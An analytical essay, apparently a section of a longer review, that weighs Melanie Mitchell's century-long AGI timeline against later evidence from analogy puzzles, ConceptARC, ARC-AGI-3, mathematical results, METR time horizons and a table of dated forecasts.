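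In Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of this reply, GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 puzzles right. It failed all 20 that required fixing one wrong letter in a sequence, though 16 of those answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. It did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

Lewis and Mitchell replied that the puzzles do not require counting. A solver doesn't have to know that b is the sixth letter, only what it means for one letter to follow another. They had checked that the models could do this. When they gave GPT-4 a made-up alphabet and asked which letter came next, it was right almost every time. They also thought converting letters to numbers defeated the purpose of the puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed to avoid arithmetic.

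A result from Webb and colleagues seems to conflict with this. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for distances of up to two places, it was right only 10.8% of the time. The two results can both be true, because GPT-4 could name the letter after t when asked but often failed to identify n as that letter when t changed to n. Webb's group would call this a counting problem. For Mitchell, recognizing which relation matters is a large part of analogy, so a model that needs a program to find the relation hasn't done what the puzzle is meant to test. But people also solve hard problems by restating them in a more familiar form, as Webb's group pointed out.

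The disagreement continues, and *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) describes the evidence on whether models can carry analogies over to new domains as conflicting. The original experiments are now out of date as evidence about timelines. Lewis and Mitchell tested models from 2022 and 2023 and deliberately asked for an answer without intermediate reasoning. OpenAI and its competitors have since trained models specifically to reason before they answer.

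### ConceptARC before and after reasoning models

A second series of experiments tested both kinds of model. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Mitchell and her colleagues found many of the puzzles too hard to be informative. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), they introduced 480 easier ones, each built around one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

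*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that people got 91% of these problems right. The program that had won a public competition on ARC got 52%, and GPT-4 got 25%. The gap made it reasonable to say that language models could not do this kind of abstraction.

At the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, one of the new reasoning models, scored between 76% and 88% on 100 of Chollet's original puzzles, depending on how much computation it used. Chollet called it "a genuine breakthrough". A study from Mitchell's group, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), then repeated the ConceptARC test on o3 and two other reasoning models. On puzzles presented as text, with each colour coded as a digit, o3 got 77% right on its first attempt. Participants in the 2023 study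 had got 73%, which is lower than the 91% figure because it counts only their first attempts.

The researchers also asked each model to state its rule, and judged whether the rule used the concept the puzzle was about. In one puzzle, the answer is the middle colour in a row. Digits stood for the colours, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rule that amounted to finding the least common digits, sorting them and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and produced the right answer only because of how the digits happened to be assigned. The table gives the results for models that could also write and run code.

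| Solver | Correct, puzzles as text | Correct, puzzles as images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 29% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 6% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 7% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | about 7% |

In the last column, the models' results are for text puzzles and people's are for images, which complicates the comparison. Only the models were given digits, so only they could use shortcuts based on digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested whether people would do the same if given digits. They replied that others had taken high scores on the same text format as proof of humanlike abstraction.

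The figure of 7% for people is also uncertain, because the researchers could not classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. Multiplying out the percentages shows that o3 gave a correct answer with the intended rule on at most 55% of the puzzles, and people did so on between 54% and 68%.

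So the second round disproved the strong claim that language models cannot form these abstractions. On text puzzles, nearly three-quarters of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule or one too unclear to classify. Even without the answers that relied on shortcuts, o3's score was about twice GPT-4's total two years earlier. Mitchell's group could still claim that models rely on shortcuts more often than people do. But that is a much weaker reason to expect human-level AI to be far away, and the speed at which the gap is closing is some evidence against a timeline of a century.

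Without code, o3 got only 6% of the image puzzles right and often misjudged the size of the grid. With code, it got 29% right but stated the intended rule for 40%. Its score therefore understated its ability to abstract, because it sometimes found the rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

Unintended rules still matter to Mitchell because they may fail in new cases. A rule based on digit codes stops working if someone assigns the colours different digits, while "take the middle one" keeps working. Her group's preliminary experiments on ARC itself suggested that models had become too dependent on the usual digit coding. In an August 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, she makes a similar point with a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. Beger and colleagues add that people will find it easier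 to work with a system that shares their concepts, but they accept that non-human reasoning can be an advantage in science, for instance in finding patterns in proteins.

If AGI means doing economically valuable work, a model's use of an odd rule is a problem only when it leads to wrong answers. Mitchell's standard includes adapting a concept to new situations, so by that standard a test that counts only correct answers can make AGI look closer than it is.

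Two of her colleagues on the 2025 study helped build a larger test of whether a rule keeps working. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. The researchers tested only models with downloadable weights, most of them fairly small, and report no results for people, so the study doesn't measure how far the best AI systems fall short of humans.

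They also compared Qwen's internal representation of each puzzle with its representations of two others, one that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and one that used a different operation. At the layer where the effect was strongest, the puzzle with the same operation was closer 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure barely changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. This suggests that the model represents something that different puzzles have in common, although the researchers have not shown that it uses these representations to produce its answers.

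A much smaller network, trained from scratch on the puzzles, solved all ten grids in only 2% of them. When Mondorf and colleagues gave it 24 examples of each puzzle instead of three, it solved all ten in 58%, more than any of the language models had with three. More examples can evidently make up for much of a missing ability to abstract, but ARC was designed to test whether a solver can succeed with only a few.

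## 2025 to December 2026: claims that AGI is near or here, and how the forecasts have fared

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that his company knew how to build AGI as people had "traditionally understood it". On the American radio show Science Friday the same week, in *'Artificial General Intelligence' Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), Mitchell predicted that people would try to redefine AGI "into existence", with a definition that fitted whatever they had built by December.

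She also disliked the term, because she doubts that even people have general intelligence. But when the host asked whether machines needed another breakthrough, she said "a couple breakthroughs", one of them in making systems more trustworthy and more aware of whether what they say is true. In 2019 she had quoted an estimate of a hundred Nobel prizes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the host's question was partly about self-awareness and she didn't say that a couple would be enough. Still, a couple is surprisingly few, given that she expects the work to take a century.

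### Mitchell's answers to Altman, Gates and Amodei

On 27 March 2025 Mitchell discussed AI hype with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan at Princeton University (transcribed in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*). Bill Gates had recently said that AI would replace doctors and teachers within a decade, and Mitchell was sceptical of predictions from people like him and Altman. She said people had expected the same of expert systems in the 1980s, but much of what a professional knows is tacit, and nobody could turn it into rules. This objection is weaker against language models, which learn from examples of people's work without anyone writing down the rules, but it still applies to knowledge that leaves no record.

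Mitchell also thought the boom felt like the lead-up to past AI winters, with huge investment and no sustainable profits at companies like OpenAI. No winter had come by December 2026. Long Yue of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn summarised a July 2026 interview in which Altman said that AGI was very close and that the industry's revenue had grown faster than anyone expected. Revenue growth doesn't resolve Mitchell's doubt, which was about profit.

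Mitchell's examples of what AI could not do were going out of date quickly. In her talk before the discussion, she described ChatGPT failing to draw a room without an elephant in it. Narayanan pointed out that Google and OpenAI had released products within the past week or so that didn't seem to have this problem. Mitchell said, "I have to update my talk every three days now."

Mitchell has become less certain that intelligence requires a body. Her 2021 paper listed "Intelligence is all in the brain" as a fallacy. At Princeton, when Narayanan said he didn't share her view of embodiment, she called her view an intuition for which she had no proof. "Even I've been surprised," she said of how much models can learn from language alone. She still predicted that learning through a body would be far more efficient. A year later she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell,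 thinking human*, that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body. Inefficient learning is a poor reason to expect a long delay before AGI. OpenAI built ChatGPT even though, by Mitchell's own account, it reportedly learned from 5,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has encountered.

She was firmer with Riley about world models, the internal representations that let a system predict outcomes and handle new situations. "I don't think large language models yet have that kind of capacity," she said. She offered no timeline and took the disagreement about timelines and scaling as a sign of how uncertain things were. In 2018 she had been "certain" that forecasts of imminent human-level AI would fail.

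Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that AI of roughly this kind could come "as early as 2026". In early 2026 he put it a year or two away. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) sets his forecast beside Mitchell's doubts about how anyone would know that it had arrived. She considered none of the proposed tests satisfactory, including one in which a machine must go online and make a million dollars. She gave physical examples of her own, noting that Tesla's software had braked for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. She also said that robots can already load a dishwasher, but a generally intelligent one would notice a dog licking the plates and rinse them again.

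### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), recorded before the announcement, Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Bu Shuqing, also of Wallstreetcn, he thought most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere between the previous model, Astra and the next one.

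Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, then declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration of the year.

Mitchell had expected people to redefine AGI to fit their products, but Brockman and Huang didn't define it at all, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) by the AGI Society, a group of AGI researchers. The society compared Astra with the tests proposed over the decades. It found that none was generally accepted and that nobody had tried several of them on Astra. A comment in *Nature* earlier in 2026 had also argued that AGI was already here, so the claim was not limited to people selling products.

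Mitchell had recorded her interview with Quanta Magazine by late July, so she wasn't answering Brockman or Huang. Asked what had surprised her most, she conceded that she "never would've dreamed" that AI could get this far just by training on huge amounts of human-made language and images. In 2019 she had expected existing methods to run into fundamental limits. Those limits may still exist, but they are further off than she thought. Companies have also added training in reasoning, tools and memory since 2019, so the progress doesn't show that scaling alone would have been enough.

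### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing world models

ARC-AGI-3 tests much of what Mitchell says language models lack. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the successors to François Chollet's grid puzzles, launched it in March 2026. The solver sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions it takes with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A solver gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

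Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score at launch was 0.51%. The later Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
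| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the other, the software also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. At the same reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% in the other.

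Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to this surrounding software, which engineers call a harness. This is only partly right, because the harness gives Astra a memory but no ideas about how to play. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also do badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same case for GPT-5.6 in July.

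The objection fits Zeng and colleagues' harness better. They had models write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this help, Claude models older than Fable 5.2 reached 99% on the public games, but people had supplied much of the method. Astra did something similar without being given that procedure. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", expressed their mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

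Five months after Mitchell told Riley that language models did not yet have the world models needed for novelty, one such model was building them, at least for small turn-based games. Those games are much more orderly than a real setting such as a kitchen with a dog in it. ARC Prize cautions that a model can saturate the benchmark without being an AGI.

The result also supports Mitchell's argument at Princeton that AI systems lacked episodic memory, so they started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless they had access to a record. Preserving Astra's reasoning raised its score by 36 percentage points. The weakness she identified was real, but a change to the surrounding software largely fixed it for these games, which one wouldn't expect of a problem that takes decades to solve.

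Her 2021 remark that machines couldn't "transfer their brilliance to any other domain" has fared worse. Her example was an Atari program that had to relearn its game if someone moved the paddle up a few pixels. When Quanta's host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, read the remark back to her in 2026, she replied that language models are "trained on everything", so in some sense they don't have to transfer anything. That answer is reasonable for mathematics, much of which is online, but less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, whose designers built the games to be unfamiliar and don't publish the ones they use for these scores. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

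### Mathematics and the comparison with Deep Blue

Before the Quanta interview, AI had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, a question about points in a plane, by unexpectedly combining two areas of mathematics. Larger results followed. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

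Mitchell asked what it would mean if machines took over pure mathematics. They might be "on their way to taking over everything", or the result might be like Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, which did not lead to advances in other fields. She leaned towards the second view. She said that even if machines solved all the Erdős problems, it would not mean that the average person had to fear for their job.

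The comparison is poor in an important respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude and Astra also write software and play unfamiliar games. Mitchell herself had told Science Friday that ChatGPT was more general than Deep Blue. Her better argument is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. A proof is right or wrong, so a machine can make many attempts and keep the one that works. She said that much of science is more open-ended and that even physics has questions that nobody has formulated well enough to have anything like a proof.

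She also recalled a program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas and produced hundreds of results, most of them junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. Machines can now check their own proofs, so the comparison no longer holds for finding a correct answer. It may still hold for deciding which questions are worth asking. Strogatz thought the models were not yet so good at that.

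None of this contradicts her 2021 paper, which listed complex mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines. But that also means that a machine proving a theorem, however famous, could not be evidence against her long timeline.

### Tasks, jobs and time horizons

Much of Mitchell's case now rests on the difference between tasks and jobs. She borrows the phrase "the tyranny of tasks" from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. AI researchers measure how well a system does on particular tasks, and people then infer that it can do the job those tasks belong to. Mitchell's example is Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that nobody should train as a radiologist because AI would take over the work within five years. Ten years later, there was a shortage of radiologists.

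METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour. METR estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

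If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in September 2027 and a year (about 2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028. Mitchell dismissed Ray Kurzweil's forecasts because he extrapolated from hardware, but that objection doesn't apply to METR's trend, which tracks what the models can do. Her distinction between tasks and jobs also weakens as tasks get longer. Someone working alone for a month has to plan, notice mistakes and decide what to do next, which is a large part of many jobs.

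However, the measure's limits support Mitchell's position. METR's tasks are largely about software, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. It also reflects a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker. A radiologist's job also includes work that no test covers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all its authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If they are right, Mitchell's hundred years will have been too long by more than ninety years, at least for cognitive work. Their main evidence is itself a recent estimate, that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Before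 the update, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of such an AI researcher before 2029.

Mitchell did not dismiss this kind of possibility when it came up in July. Her son, who is doing a PhD in machine learning, worries that AI will soon do all the research in the field and improve itself. She said she would be worried if she were his age, and that she didn't know whether she would think the same.

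### Where the dated forecasts stand

Mitchell gave no new date in her interviews with Science Friday, Narayanan or Quanta. The table compares her forecasts and observations with the predictions she disputed or cited as hype.

| Source | Forecast or claim | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 2019 | Human-level AI is more than a hundred years away | After 2119 | Open |
| Mitchell, 2019 | Existing approaches will meet fundamental limits | No date | Open, but progress has gone far beyond what she expected |
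| Mitchell, 2021 | Self-driving cars are harder than people expected | No date | Partly here. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities |
| Mitchell, 2021 | Housekeeping robots are harder than expected | No date | Still true. Robots can load dishwashers but are not in general use |
| Mitchell, 2021 | Conversational companions are harder than expected | No date | Overtaken. ChatGPT has about a billion users |
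| Mitchell, 2021 | Machines can't transfer skill to another domain | No date | Out of date |
| Shane Legg, 2008 | Human-level AI by the mid-2020s | About 2025 | Disputed |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2015 | AI better than people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition in 5 to 10 years | 2020–2025 | Missed, at least for vision |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI will replace radiologists within five years | 2021 | Missed |
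| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year | 2020 | Missed |

Mitchell's four claims from 2021 described the situation at the time, so later progress doesn't make them false, but it does make them weaker evidence for a long timeline. Conversational companions, long promised, became a mass product within two years of her paper. Self-driving cars took much longer than Musk promised, but Waymo now publishes research comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers.

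AI did not meet Zuckerberg's goal for vision. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 still did far worse than people on ConceptARC puzzles shown as images. AI has come much closer to what he described for language.

Legg's forecast, one of the two that Mitchell was "certain" would fall short, is the hardest to score. He made it 18 years in advance, and it was about right by Brockman's standard, but too early if human-level AI must also cope with situations like the dog at the dishwasher.
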